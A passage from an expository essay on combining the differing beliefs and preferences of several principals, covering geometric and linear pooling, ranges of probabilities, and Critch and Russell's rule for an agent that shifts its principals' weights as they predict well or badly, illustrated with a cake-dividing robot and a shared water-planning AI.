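| Geometric pooling | 0.504 | 0.122 | 0.374 |

Both kinds of group oppose the duel at first. Suppose everyone then learns that the second man does not have a better weapon. By Bayes' rule, a group that used linear pooling should raise the first man's chance of winning to 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83, and favour the duel. But the two men now put that chance at 0.94 and 0.5. If the group averages these new estimates, it gets 0.72 and still opposes the duel, even though it would have planned to favour it on hearing this news. Dietrich points out that such a group can make a series of bets on which it is certain to lose money. With geometric pooling, the first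 man's chance is about 0.805 whether the group updates its earlier pooled estimate or pools the men's new ones, so it favours the duel either way.

### Dietrich's theorem

Dietrich proves that geometric pooling is the only way to avoid this inconsistency under certain assumptions. The group and its members all maximise expected utility, and the members' beliefs can change while their tastes stay fixed. There is always at least one state that everyone considers possible. The rule for merging preferences must also meet three conditions:

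- *Dynamic rationality*: when everyone learns that an event has happened, the group's new preferences are its old preferences conditional on that event.
- *Minimal Pareto*: if all the members have the same probabilities for every event and are all indifferent between two acts, the group is indifferent too.
- *Continuity*: small changes in the members' preferences lead to only small changes in the group's.

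Unless there are exactly two states, a rule meets these conditions if and only if it combines utilities in a weighted sum and beliefs by geometric pooling. With two states, the conditions also allow linear pooling, because learning which state is true leaves no uncertainty. Dick and Jane's example has four states, because E may or may not happen, and the signal may or may not appear in either case. In a version of the theorem that lets tastes change, the weights may depend on the members' tastes but not on their beliefs.

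Minimal Pareto is much weaker than the restricted rule, which applies whenever people agree on the probabilities relevant to a particular choice. Dietrich wants to exclude cases in which that agreement rests on conflicting beliefs. For example, people may all expect Brexit to harm the British economy, but for different reasons. Some trust government advisers and think the advisers predicted harm, while others don't trust the advisers and think they denied there would be harm.

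The weaker condition has a drawback, because geometric pooling can change a probability that everyone agrees on. Suppose two engineers are predicting the day of a rocket launch.

| | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| First engineer | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Second engineer | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Linear pooling | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Geometric pooling | 0.274 | 0.363 | 0.363 |

Both engineers prefer a 25% chance of a prize to a bet that wins the same prize if the launch is on Monday. The group that uses geometric pooling prefers the bet, which breaks the restricted rule. If the group distinguished only between "Monday" and "another day", however, geometric pooling would give Monday a probability of 0.2. The result of geometric pooling therefore depends on how finely the group divides the possibilities, whereas linear pooling gives 0.2 in both cases.

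Dietrich replies that linear pooling is not fully stable in practice either, because people who become aware of new possibilities often revise their probabilities for the old ones. Any rule that satisfies both his conditions and the restricted rule would have to be both linear and geometric, and he conjectures that it must take the group's beliefs from one person.

Geometric pooling also gives great influence to anyone who considers a state nearly impossible. Suppose one person gives a disaster a 50% chance and another gives it one in a million. With equal weights, linear pooling gives about 25%, but geometric pooling gives about 0.1%. If the second person gives it no chance, so does the group. A person who wanted to stop the group from preparing for the disaster could therefore do so just by reporting a probability of zero.

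This sensitivity is useful when people have good evidence for ruling something out. In the urn example, suppose the two people report probabilities for all four combinations of colours. The one who drew white first gives "white, white" 0.1 and "white, black" 0.9. The other gives "white, white" 0.1 and "black, white" 0.9. "White, white" is the only combination both consider possible, so geometric pooling correctly gives it a probability of 1. If they report only the probability of an even number, geometric pooling gives 0.1, as linear pooling does.

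The states therefore have to include whatever people have privately observed. Dietrich contrasts learning that it is raining with hearing a radio forecast of rain. If the states describe only the weather, the forecast makes some of them less likely but does not rule any out. Likewise, when the two partners each consult an independent adviser and estimate 75%, geometric pooling gives 75%. It gives the correct 90% only if the states also specify what each adviser said.

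### Should the order make no difference?

Yang (2024), in *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, disputes that a group should reach the same result whether it first pools its members' probabilities or first updates them. In the paper's example, two experts, Alice and Bob, advise a decision-maker about a disease.

| | No outbreak | Mild outbreak | Severe outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, at first | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
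| Bob, at first | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Alice, after learning that there is an outbreak | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bob, after learning that there is an outbreak | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A decision-maker who sees only the last two rows and trusts the experts equally will give mild and severe outbreaks a probability of 50% each. A decision-maker who saw the original forecasts knows that Alice thought an outbreak unlikely, so has reason to trust her less. Averaging first and then updating takes this into account, and gives a severe outbreak a probability of 0.5/0.55, or about 91%.

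For Dick and Jane, too, updating the original average shifts weight towards the better forecaster. Suppose the signal has a probability of 0.8 if E happens and 0.2 if it does not. Before seeing it, Dick gave the signal a probability of 0.26 and Jane gave it 0.38. Updating the original average gives the same result as averaging their updated beliefs with weights in the ratio 26 to 38, so Jane's weight rises from 50% to 59%.

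Geometric pooling cannot reward forecasters this way. It gives no answer for Alice and Bob, because there is no state that both consider possible. Suppose instead that Alice thinks an outbreak would be nine times as likely to be mild as severe, and Bob thinks the reverse. Once they learn of an outbreak, geometric pooling with equal weights gives mild and severe 50% each, however unlikely Alice had thought an outbreak was. If Alice had given an outbreak a 10% chance and Bob 99%, averaging their probabilities and then updating would make a severe outbreak 83% likely.

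Yang therefore requires the order to make no difference only when the experts agree on the probability of every state outside the event they learn about. In that case they also gave the event itself the same probability, so learning that it happened gives no reason to trust one of them more. Suppose Alice and Bob had both given "no outbreak" 40%, but Alice had given a mild outbreak 50% and a severe one 10%, while Bob had given them 20% and 40%. After learning of an outbreak, the group would give a mild one a probability of about 58% in either order.

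In Yang's model, the decision-maker has their own tastes and takes only beliefs from the experts. The decision-maker also follows unanimous advice, values an act more if all the experts come to value it more, and respects the sure-thing principle. With at least three states, Yang's weaker requirement then leads to linear pooling with fixed weights. If the order must never matter, the decision-maker has to adopt a single expert's beliefs. This is consistent with Dietrich's theorem, because geometric pooling does not always follow unanimous advice, as the engineers showed.

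These results suggest that a group using linear pooling in a long-running policy can average its members' beliefs once, at the start, and then update the result by Bayes' rule. It will then keep to its plans, and Dietrich's complaint applies only if it averages again after each observation. However, someone has to choose when to start. A group that forms just before the signal ends up at 0.5, while one that forms just after it and counts Dick and Jane equally ends up at 0.47.

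How much the choice of method matters depends partly on how long people keep disagreeing. *Bayesian social aggregation with accumulating evidence* (Pivato 2022) considers people who disagree about the laws behind a random process and update their beliefs as they watch it. Pivato applies the Pareto principle only to preferences that remain stable in the long run. For example, two people who want to bet on whether a coin favours heads will usually lose interest after watching enough tosses, so the planner need not respect their wish to bet. This restricted principle implies that the planner should add up people's utilities, but it connects the planner's beliefs with theirs only through a weak compatibility condition. A planner who must act before the evidence arrives still needs another way to choose probabilities.

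### Keeping a range of probabilities

A group can also use a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. Alon and Gayer (2016), in *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors*, treat disagreement between individuals as a source of uncertainty for society. In their model, each individual has one distribution, and society scores each act by its lowest expected utility across its set. Alon and Gayer show that two Pareto-type conditions hold exactly when society's utility is a weighted average of individual utilities and its set contains only weighted averages of the individuals' distributions.

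If Dick and Jane's group keeps every probability of E from 0.1 to 0.3, it values a bet on E at 0.1 and a bet against E at 0.7. So it prefers an 18% chance of the prize to a bet on E, and a 78% chance to a bet against E. A group that used the average of 0.2 would prefer the bet in both cases.

Such a range can also reflect uncertainty about whom to trust. In *Aggregation of Multiple Prior Opinions*, Crès, Gilboa and Vieille (2010) let both the experts and the decision-maker hold sets of probabilities. They show that, under a Pareto condition, the decision-maker uses a set of possible weightings of the experts. The decision-maker's set of probabilities then contains every average formed by taking one probability from each expert's set and applying one of those weightings. Suppose Dick's probabilities for E run from 0.05 to 0.2 and Jane's from 0.15 to 0.35. If each person's weight can range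 from 25% to 75%, the group's probabilities run from 0.075 to about 0.31.

*Robust Social Decisions* (Danan, Gajdos and colleagues, 2016) illustrates its two rules for combining ranges with a European climate policy. The French government thinks the chance of warming by at least 4°C under the policy is between 10% and 50%, while the British government puts it between 40% and 60%. If the European Commission respects every preference that both governments hold at every probability in their ranges, it can use only the overlap, from 40% to 50%. If it respects such preferences only when the two governments have the same tastes about the outcomes involved, it can use anything from 10% to 60%.

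The second approach also works when the ranges do not overlap. If the French range were 10% to 30%, the Commission could still use any probability from 10% to 60%, including 35%, which neither government would consider plausible.

A range of probabilities often leaves options unranked. Suppose the Commission can build a sea wall that costs 4 and prevents a loss of 10 if the warming happens. If the probability of warming is between 40% and 50%, the expected loss without the wall is 4 to 5, so building is at least as good throughout that range. If the range is 10% to 60%, the expected loss without the wall is 1 to 6, and the probabilities alone give the Commission no reason to prefer either option.

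It could pick either one, or it could adopt a rule that gives every act a single score. Danan and colleagues show that almost any consistent way of completing the ranking scores an act $f$ by

$$V(f) = \alpha(f)\min_{p\in P} \mathrm{E}_p[u(f)] + \bigl(1-\alpha(f)\bigr)\max_{p\in P} \mathrm{E}_p[u(f)],$$

where $P$ is the set of probabilities and $\alpha(f)$, between 0 and 1, measures how cautiously the group evaluates the act. If $\alpha$ is always 1, the group considers only the worst case, as Alon and Gayer's society does. In the sea wall example, not building scores $-1 - 5\alpha$, so the Commission builds if $\alpha$ is above 0.6. A group that keeps a range therefore still has to choose how cautious to be, and neither the principals' beliefs nor their tastes make that choice for it.

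A worst-case rule can also bring back the problem of abandoned plans. Suppose everyone agrees that a third of the balls in an urn are red. Ann is sure the others are black, and Bob is sure they are yellow. The group can choose a ticket that wins on black or yellow, or one that wins on red or yellow. The first has a two-thirds chance of winning under either belief. The second has only a one-third chance under Ann's belief, so the group chooses the first.

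Someone then draws a ball and announces that it is not yellow. After updating, Ann gives red a one-third chance and Bob is certain the ball is red. In the worst case, the black-or-yellow ticket is now sure to lose, while the red-or-yellow ticket has a one-third chance of winning. The group therefore wants to switch, even though both tickets would have won on yellow. Yang notes that economists still disagree about how people who are sensitive to this kind of uncertainty should update.

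### When everyone has the same range

Spurious unanimity can arise even when all the principals consider the same probabilities plausible. In *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, Kurata and Nakamura give an example with two politicians. Both think the probability of state A is between 0.2 and 0.8. The status quo is worth 0 to each of them. A reform is worth 30 to the first and −70 to the second in state A, and these values are swapped in state B.

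The first politician expects 10 from the reform if the probability of state A is 0.8, but −50 if it is 0.2. For the second, these two figures are swapped. Each therefore has a plausible probability under which the reform is better, so neither will say that the status quo is at least as good.

Kurata and Nakamura ask whether a group should respect this kind of shared hesitation, on the principle that if no member judges one act at least as good as another, the group should not do so either. This principle would prevent the group from judging the status quo at least as good as the reform. But a group that weights the politicians equally values the reform at −20 in both states, so it should prefer the status quo whatever the probabilities. The politicians hesitate for opposite reasons, since each can justify the reform only with a probability that makes it worse for the other.

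Kurata and Nakamura prove that if the principals' tastes are diverse, the group can follow this principle and give several people's tastes positive weight only if those people all have the same single probability distribution. Otherwise, one person must determine the group's tastes, even if everyone has the same set of probability distributions.

They avoid this result by applying the principle only to acts whose outcomes the principals value in the same way. Suppose the reform is now worth 30 to both politicians in state A and −70 in state B, so it is worthwhile if the probability of state A is at least 0.7. The first politician's range is 0.6 to 0.8, and the second's is 0.2 to 0.3. Neither can say that the reform is at least as good as the status quo, so the group must not say so either. The group therefore cannot use 0.8 as its only probability, even though 0.8 lies within the first politician's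 range.

If we pick any one plausible probability distribution from each principal, the group's set must contain some weighted average of them. When the principals' ranges overlap, the group must therefore keep every probability that they all accept. In the climate example, the Commission's range must include everything from 40% to 50%. If it also follows Danan and colleagues' condition for shared tastes, its range must stay between 10% and 60%.

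Here, the Commission cannot replace its range with a single best estimate without breaking the new condition, but the two politicians' group can, because any number between 0.3 and 0.6 satisfies that condition. Kurata and Nakamura suggest that a group that needs a complete ranking should combine the sets and then apply a separate decision rule, such as the worst-case rule. The resulting ranking satisfies their condition only in a weaker sense.

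### Using the decision-maker's own estimate

Economists of the "ex post school", such as Peter Hammond, apply the Pareto principle to outcomes, but not to acts when people disagree about how likely their outcomes are. The principals' tastes determine the group's utility function. The decision-maker combines this function with probabilities of his or her own, which may lie outside the range of the principals' beliefs.

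Mongin complains that the school does not explain where the decision-maker's probabilities should come from. At best, he writes, its members offer the reasonable but vague advice to take all relevant information into account. That information may include the principals' beliefs. In the urn example, the observer becomes certain of the answer only by learning both people's probabilities and working out what they must have seen. So a decision-maker who takes the ex post approach may still need to find out what the principals believe.

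Some critics, including the philosopher John Broome, object that outcomes are themselves uncertain prospects, as the end of the old way of life was in the bridge example. If so, the reason for not applying the Pareto principle to acts is also a reason for not applying it to outcomes.

The way outcomes are described can affect the decision. Suppose two siblings value a holding of company shares at $150 because they expect the price to rise, but the trustee of their fund knows the shares will probably be worth only $80. If she treats "owning the shares" as a final outcome and respects the siblings' preference for it, she will pay $100 for them. Her own estimate of the price will have no effect, because the siblings' beliefs are already part of the utility she uses. She can avoid this by describing the outcome as the money the siblings will eventually receive. But the problem can return, because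 they may value that money partly for what they expect it to buy. In practice, she can stop refining the description once any remaining disagreements about the facts are too small to change her decision.

If the decision-maker has all the principals' evidence and more, pooling their probabilities would discard the extra evidence. If a principal has evidence that the decision-maker lacks, the principal's probability is a useful clue to it. Suppose a trustee and a principal both start by giving a project a 50% chance of success. The trustee's research lowers her estimate to 20%, while the principal consults an adviser and arrives at 75%. If the research and the adviser's opinion are independent, the combined odds of success are 1:4 multiplied by 3:1, or 3:4, a probability of about 43%. If the trustee's research already included the adviser's opinion, she should stay at 20%. An equal-weight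 average of the two estimates gives 47.5% in both cases.

A decision-maker with better information may choose an act that every principal opposes. Showing them the evidence will often resolve the conflict, and lets them check the reasoning. Some disagreement may remain because they started with different probabilities, and the decision-maker needs a starting probability too. If Dick and Jane saw five independent signals, each four times as likely if E happens as if it doesn't, they would reach 0.991 and 0.998, so their starting points would hardly matter. After only one signal, they would be at 0.31 and 0.63. When the evidence is this weak, the decision-maker's estimate depends heavily on a starting probability that may be no better justified than Dick's or Jane's. Pooling theirs is a reasonable way to choose it.

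## Keeping every shared preference by shifting priority over time

Any way of merging Dick's and Jane's probabilities will overrule some of the preferences they share. To respect all of them, a group must give up on a merged belief and let each person's weight change as events unfold. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) worked out how an agent, such as a robot, a company or an AI system, would have to do this when it serves several principals who disagree about what it will observe as it acts.

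### Dividing a cake

In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it is red, and Bob is 90% sure it is green. They choose the robot's policy before it sees the cake.

An even split is worth 20 to each of them. Suppose the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this policy, and so does Bob. Both prefer it to the even split, so the full Pareto principle requires the robot to prefer it too.

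A robot that gives Alice a fixed weight $r$ and Bob $1-r$ cannot follow this policy. Once it has seen the cake, giving Alice everything scores $30r$, giving Bob everything scores $30(1-r)$, and splitting scores 20, whatever the colour. The robot splits the cake if $r$ is between 1/3 and 2/3, and otherwise gives it all to the person with more weight. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, two options tie and the robot could use the colour to choose between them, but the person with less weight would still never get more than half, so no fixed weights let both people expect more than 20.

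The robot can follow the policy if it multiplies each person's weight by the probability that person gave to the colour it sees. If the weights start out equal and the cake is red, Alice's becomes 0.5 × 0.9 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1, which rescale to 0.9 and 0.1 so that they add up to one. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, splitting it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 3, so Alice gets it. If the cake is green, the scores for giving it to Alice and to Bob swap, and Bob gets it.

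The robot may still split the cake after the weights shift. If half a cake were worth 28 to each person, the robot would split it whatever its colour. Alice and Bob would want it to, because each expects only 27 from the bet.

The starting weights also matter, and the Pareto principle does not determine them. The table shows what the robot does for every starting weight, ignoring ties.

| Alice's starting weight | Red cake | Green cake | Alice expects | Bob expects |
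|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | All to Bob | All to Bob | 0 | 30 |
| 5% to 18% | Split | All to Bob | 18 | 29 |
| 18% to 82% | All to Alice | All to Bob | 27 | 27 |
| 82% to 95% | All to Alice | Split | 29 | 18 |
| Above 95% | All to Alice | All to Alice | 30 | 0 |

All five policies are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy is better for one person without being worse for the other. Alice and Bob still have to bargain over which one to adopt.

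### The theorem

Critch and Russell prove that the same rule applies to any number of principals and any series of observations. Let $w_j$ be principal $j$'s starting weight, and let $P_j(o)$ be the probability that this principal gave to everything the agent has observed so far, given what the agent did. Apart from some ties that arise when a weight is zero, a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when there are starting weights for which the agent always chooses an action $a$ that maximises

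$$\sum_j w_j\,P_j(o)\,\mathrm{E}_j[U_j \mid o, a].$$

The last term is the utility that principal $j$ would expect after seeing the same observations. The agent therefore judges each principal's interests by that principal's own model of the world. It also gives more weight to principals whose models predicted its observations well.

The proof has two steps. The agent can toss a coin before it acts to choose between any two policies, and each principal's expected utility is then an average of its values under the two policies. Because all such averages are available, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of the principals' expected utilities, each calculated from that principal's own beliefs.

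An agent might believe that a hidden coin has already decided whose model of the world is true and whose utility function counts, picking Alice with probability $w$ and Bob with probability $1-w$. It would then value any policy at $w$ times Alice's expected utility plus $1-w$ times Bob's, which is the weighted sum from the first step. It would also treat its observations as evidence about the coin. A red cake is nine times as likely in Alice's model as in Bob's, so by Bayes' rule, seeing one multiplies the odds that the coin picked Alice, and therefore the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's, by nine.

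*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017), an earlier version of the work, calls the coin a fiction. The coin ties what is true to what ought to happen, since either Alice is right about the world and her wishes count, or Bob is right and his do. Neither of them has to believe this. Critch adds that a person who acted this way might feel they were discovering the answer to a moral question by observing the world.

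Critch and Russell's rule reduces to Harsanyi's weighted sum when the principals have the same beliefs, because they then give every observation the same probability and the ratio of their weights never changes. When they have the same tastes, it reduces to linear pooling followed by Bayesian updating. Under the rule, a better forecaster's tastes gain influence along with their beliefs, whereas under linear pooling only their beliefs do.

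Small differences in forecasts compound quickly. If one principal gave each of twenty observations a probability of 0.6 and the other gave each 0.5, the ratio of their weights changes by a factor of 1.2 per observation, or about 38 in total. The change is slower if some observations favour the other principal. Suppose one principal thinks a daily event has a 60% chance and the other thinks 50%, and it happens on exactly 60% of days. The ratio then changes by a factor of only 1.5 in twenty days, but by 56 in two hundred days and by more than 500 million in a thousand.

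### Why the impossibility theorem still holds

The impossibility theorem applies to groups that have one probability distribution over the original states and one fixed utility for each outcome. The cake-dividing robot has no such pair. With equal starting weights, it values the colour policy at 27 and values always giving the cake to Alice, or always to Bob, at 15.

Suppose the robot had a single probability $p$ that the cake is red, and valued "all to Alice" at $A$ and "all to Bob" at $B$ whatever the colour. The colour policy would then be worth $pA + (1-p)B$. This is an average of $A$ and $B$, so it can't be greater than both. The robot can prefer the colour policy to both of the others only if the value of giving Alice the cake depends on the cake's colour.

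The robot thus has a state-dependent utility, like the group that added up Dick's and Jane's scores. It has a single probability distribution and a single utility function over a larger set of states, in which each state also specifies how the hidden coin landed. But the utility of an outcome then depends on how the coin landed, and the coin's probabilities only represent how much priority each person has.

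In exchange, the agent keeps every preference its principals share at the start, and it never has a reason to abandon its plan. If it went back to equal weights after seeing a red cake, it would split the cake, which neither Alice nor Bob wanted it to do when they chose the policy.

### A robot on a frozen lake

*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) implements a small agent of this kind. The agent moves around a simulated grid called FrozenLake, where one principal wants it to reach goal 1 and the other wants it to reach goal 2. The first principal believes that every move succeeds, while the second believes that the ice is slippery and each move has a 20% chance of sending the agent to the wrong neighbouring square.

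In a run where every move succeeded, the agent set off towards goal 2. Each successful move multiplied the first principal's relative weight by 1/0.8 = 1.25. After eight moves this weight had risen about sixfold, and at the ninth frame the agent turned towards goal 1. In a run on slippery ice, the first move failed. The first principal had thought this impossible, so their weight fell to zero and the agent headed for goal 2.

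The researchers also estimated how the losing principal would view the agent's prospects from each position, by running 100 simulations from there in a world that worked as that principal believed. In the first run, the second principal would have stayed optimistic until the agent turned, and then expected much less. In the second run, the first principal would have known after one move that the agent would never reach goal 1.

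The experiment confirms that the agent follows the theorem, but it involved no human principals, and the researchers gave the agent both models of the ice in advance. In NIPS's published reviews of the paper (2018), one reviewer objected that this was planning and not reinforcement learning, since the agent did not learn from rewards.

Later work has not developed the idea very far. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that learns what several people want by watching them work, and then maximises the sum of their payoffs. It deals with people who have different preferences and may be tempted to misrepresent them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites Critch and Russell for the point that Harsanyi's theorem requires common beliefs. In an interview with Filan (2020), Critch said that individuals had taken an interest in the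 research but there had been no flurry of follow-up work.

### The argument from consent

The best reason to keep the full Pareto principle is that principals may be free to refuse. Suppose Alice and Bob could each buy a small cake, worth 24 to them, instead of sharing the robot's. They would both turn down a robot that always splits the cake, from which each expects only 20, but accept the colour policy, from which each expects 27. This argument holds even if their reasons for agreeing are incompatible, because each decides whether to sign using their own estimates.

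Critch made a more general version of this argument in the interview. A mediator often does not know how good each side's fallback is. If the proposed policy could be made better for one side without making it worse for the other, leaving it as it is creates an unnecessary risk that the first side will reject it.

Critch and Russell give the examples of a team that could share an office assistant, a family with jointly controlled robots, and companies or nations that could share a security system. Their most serious case is two nations that must decide whether to build a powerful AI system together. If neither likes the terms, they may race to build separate systems, with less time to make either one safe.

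The argument has less force when people cannot refuse. A government does not need every citizen's consent to build a bridge, and children whose money a trustee invests have no fallback. People may also find a merged policy good enough to accept. If Alice and Bob's own cakes were worth 15 instead of 24, they would accept the even split, although they would still prefer the colour policy.

Even a Pareto-optimal policy may be unacceptable to someone. If Bob's fallback is worth 28 and Alice's is worth 20, none of the five policies in the table satisfies both. They could agree to toss a coin to choose between the colour policy and the one that splits a red cake and gives Bob a green one. Alice would then expect 22.5 and Bob 28. Critch lists finding such a compromise among the problems his theorem leaves open.

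Another NIPS reviewer doubted that principals would insist on Pareto optimality, because people often prefer a fairer arrangement to a Pareto-optimal one that is unfair to them. Critch does not present the theorem as a recommendation. He told Filan that simply running the formula could do harm, since people might sign up enthusiastically and then suffer badly because their beliefs were wrong.

### Bets on things nobody cares about

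Alice and Bob's agreement on the colour policy is a spurious unanimity. One of them gets the whole cake whatever the colour, so the policy produces a total utility of 30, while an even split produces 40. The policy also fails the no-betting Pareto test, because no single probability of red would make both of them prefer it to an even split. Alice prefers it only if the probability is above 2/3, and Bob only if it is below 1/3.

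Critch and Russell accept that their rule settles bets of this kind. They compare it to a $100 bet between two people on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. His birth year may not matter to any other decision the two make, but it matters to whoever holds the stakes. A Pareto-optimal agent likewise holds the stakes on every observation its principals disagree about, and the stakes are control over its future actions.

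In *A Case for Incomplete Markets*, Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015) prove a result about markets that makes this objection more precise. Suppose consumers disagree about probabilities and an allocation is Pareto-optimal by their own beliefs. If two consumers who disagree both receive something, the allocation cannot be Pareto-optimal under the true probabilities, whatever those are.

The cake example shows how this can happen even when one person is exactly right. Suppose the true chance of red is 90%, as Alice believes. On average, the colour policy gives Alice 27 and Bob 3. The robot could instead ignore the colour and spin a wheel, splitting the cake 30% of the time and giving it all to Alice otherwise. Alice would still average 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 30 = 27, while Bob would average 6. Bob would be better off and Alice would be no worse off, but Bob would reject this offer because he expects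 27 from the colour policy.

However, choosing the wheel's odds requires knowing the true chance of red. An even split avoids this, but it is better for both people only if the chance is between 1/3 and 2/3. Blume and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty. In their example, there are two possible states, and one trader thinks the first has a 60% chance while the other thinks it has a 40% chance. An even division is better for both than the market outcome only if the true chance is between about 45% and 55%. Market designers are no more likely than traders to know the true probability, so Blume and colleagues ask how wide a range of true probabilities would make a given restriction on trade beneficial.

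### Losing influence through failed predictions

Economists had already found a similar shift of power in markets. In *The Market Organism*, Blume and Easley (2006) describe equally patient traders with logarithmic utility, who therefore divide their investments in proportion to their probabilities. When an event happens, the ratio of two traders' wealth is multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (2012) derives the same pattern for people who use the Kelly criterion, a rule for sizing bets so that wealth grows as fast as possible in the long run. If two such bettors start with $50 each and give an event probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, they have $90 and $10 after it happens.

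In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), Blume and Easley show that in any Pareto-optimal allocation, only people's beliefs and patience determine who survives in the long run. Among equally patient traders in the simpler market, anyone whose beliefs are further from the truth than someone else's eventually consumes almost nothing. In the earlier example, the principal who put the daily event at 50% was off by only ten percentage points, but lost almost all influence within a thousand days.

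A principal with very little weight may still get some of what they want. If Bob wants the robot to water his plants and this doesn't make Alice worse off, the robot will do it as long as Bob has any weight. But when their interests conflict, the robot will almost always side with Alice.

Good forecasting doesn't seem to justify this much control over an agent's goals. A patient who misjudges the odds of recovery has no less interest in recovering. Critch and Russell's rule gives each person a single weight for both beliefs and tastes, so a group cannot weigh the two separately, as it can under the restricted Pareto rule.

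The principals could agree that nobody's weight may fall below some minimum. In the cake example, a minimum of 40% would keep both weights between 1/3 and 2/3, so the robot would always split the cake. The minimum protects the loser, but it gives up the full Pareto principle, because both people expect 20 instead of 27. Critch told Filan that this was a trade-off between fairness and cooperation, and that he did not know the right balance.

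### Will the losers keep to the agreement?

The expected gains from betting depend on the loser accepting the outcome. Suppose Alice and Bob adopt the colour policy, but either can later force the robot to split the cake. The loser will do so, which is Bob if the cake is red and Alice if it is green. The robot then always splits the cake, so the policy is worth only 20 to each of them. If they foresee this and each has a fallback worth 24, they will not agree to share the robot.

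Critch and Russell say that building bets into a contract could make negotiations more successful, provided that the principals remain willing to uphold the contract after the bets are settled. Desai and colleagues thought a principal who lost such a bet might be tempted to end the cooperation, so they simulated the losing principal's expectations. On the frozen lake, the losing principal would have been tempted after the ninth frame in one run and after a single move in the other.

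A court can enforce an ordinary contract, but two nations that share an AI system may have no court that both obey. They could try to build a system that neither could take back, but then they could not correct it if it went wrong. The theorem does not cover this choice, since it assumes that the principals choose a policy once and then leave the agent alone. Critch and Russell leave to future work the case in which the principals keep some control over the agent.

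### Disagreement that survives discussion

The theorem assumes that Alice's and Bob's beliefs are common knowledge and that neither still wants to change their mind. Without this assumption, a bet could reveal information. If Alice learned that Bob was eager to bet on green, she might wonder whether he had evidence that she lacked.

This matters most for people who started with the same probabilities and differ only because they have seen different things. *No Trade Under Verifiable Information* (2025) recounts a 1982 result by Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis that such people eventually agree if they take turns announcing their estimates and learn from each other's announcements. *Inertial Updating with General Information* (2025) summarises a related result by Milgrom and Stokey. Under standard assumptions, Bayesian traders who start with the same probabilities and efficient holdings cannot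 use new information to find bets that all of them want.

Shifting priority helps only when people's starting probabilities differ. Critch thinks they usually do, because people differ in their genes, culture and education. But he also told Filan that people who seem to disagree persistently can always find some confusion or difference in information if they talk for longer. If so, real principals will rarely meet the theorem's conditions, and an agent that takes their stated beliefs as final may settle bets they would have called off after talking longer.

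Critch gave the hypothetical example of agreeing to use the interview's recording software because he assumed it protected his privacy, while Filan knew it did not. The plan would look good to both of them at the start, but only because Filan had withheld what he knew. In the 2017 paper, Critch suggests that principals might trade information for priority, with one giving up some starting weight in return for evidence the other holds. He leaves the design of such a trade to future work.

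The agent also has to find out what the principals believe. One NIPS reviewer thought that they would want to describe their beliefs accurately, because good predictions increase their weight. The cake example shows that this is not always true. Suppose Alice reports honestly, but Bob, who is 90% sure the cake is green, reports 50%. If the cake is green, his weight is still five times Alice's, and he gets the whole cake. If it is red, Alice's weight is only 0.9 to Bob's 0.5, so the robot splits the cake instead of giving it all to her. Given his true beliefs, Bob expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29, which is 2 more than if he told the truth. Alice, who thinks the cake is probably red, expects only 18.

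## One AI, two principals: the same case under three rules

In this invented case, two neighbouring towns, A and B, share an AI that plans their water supply. The numbers are chosen so that three of the rules discussed so far each recommend a different policy. The AI must commit to a policy before the season starts, when nobody knows whether the river will run high or low. A puts the probability of a high river at 0.8, and B puts it at 0.2. The towns have seen the same data, and neither changed its estimate after hearing the other's.

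Policy X is a contract that gives all the river's water to A if the river is high and to B if it is low. Policy Y supplies both towns from a reservoir. Policy Z builds a shared canal that works well only when the river is high. Each town cares only about its own supply, and the two utility scales are comparable.

| Policy | River high (A, B) | River low (A, B) | A expects | B expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
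| X: winner takes all | 10, 0 | 0, 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Y: reservoir | 6, 6 | 6, 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Z: canal | 9, 9 | 3.5, 3.5 | 7.9 | 4.6 |

Both towns rank X first, so the full Pareto principle requires choosing X. An AI that follows Critch and Russell's rule with equal starting weights also chooses X, because it judges each town's interests by that town's own beliefs. An AI that averages the towns' beliefs and tastes gives a high river a probability of 0.5 and chooses Z. A cautious AI that considers every probability from 0.2 to 0.8 and scores each policy by its lowest expected utility in that range chooses Y. The scores below are averages across the two towns.

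| Rule | X | Y | Z | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each town's own beliefs | 8 | 6 | 6.25 | X |
| Average of the beliefs | 5 | 6 | 6.25 | Z |
| Worst case from 0.2 to 0.8 | 5 | 6 | 4.6 | Y |

The first two rows differ only in the score for X. Y and Z give both towns the same thing in each state, so each gets the same score whether the AI averages the beliefs or the expected utilities first. Under X, each town gets the water in the state it considers likely, which adds 3 to the score if the AI uses the towns' own beliefs.

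Neither merged rule produces a comfortable compromise, because B ranks Z last and A ranks Y last. By the towns' own estimates, choosing Z instead of X leaves A only 0.1 worse off but B 3.4 worse off, while choosing Y instead of X leaves each town 2 worse off.

### Is the AI right to reject X?

X fails the no-betting Pareto test because no shared belief would make both towns prefer X to Y, or both prefer X to Z. A prefers X to Y only if the probability of a high river is above 0.6, and B only if it is below 0.4. A prefers X to Z only if the probability is above about 0.78, and B only if it is below about 0.42.

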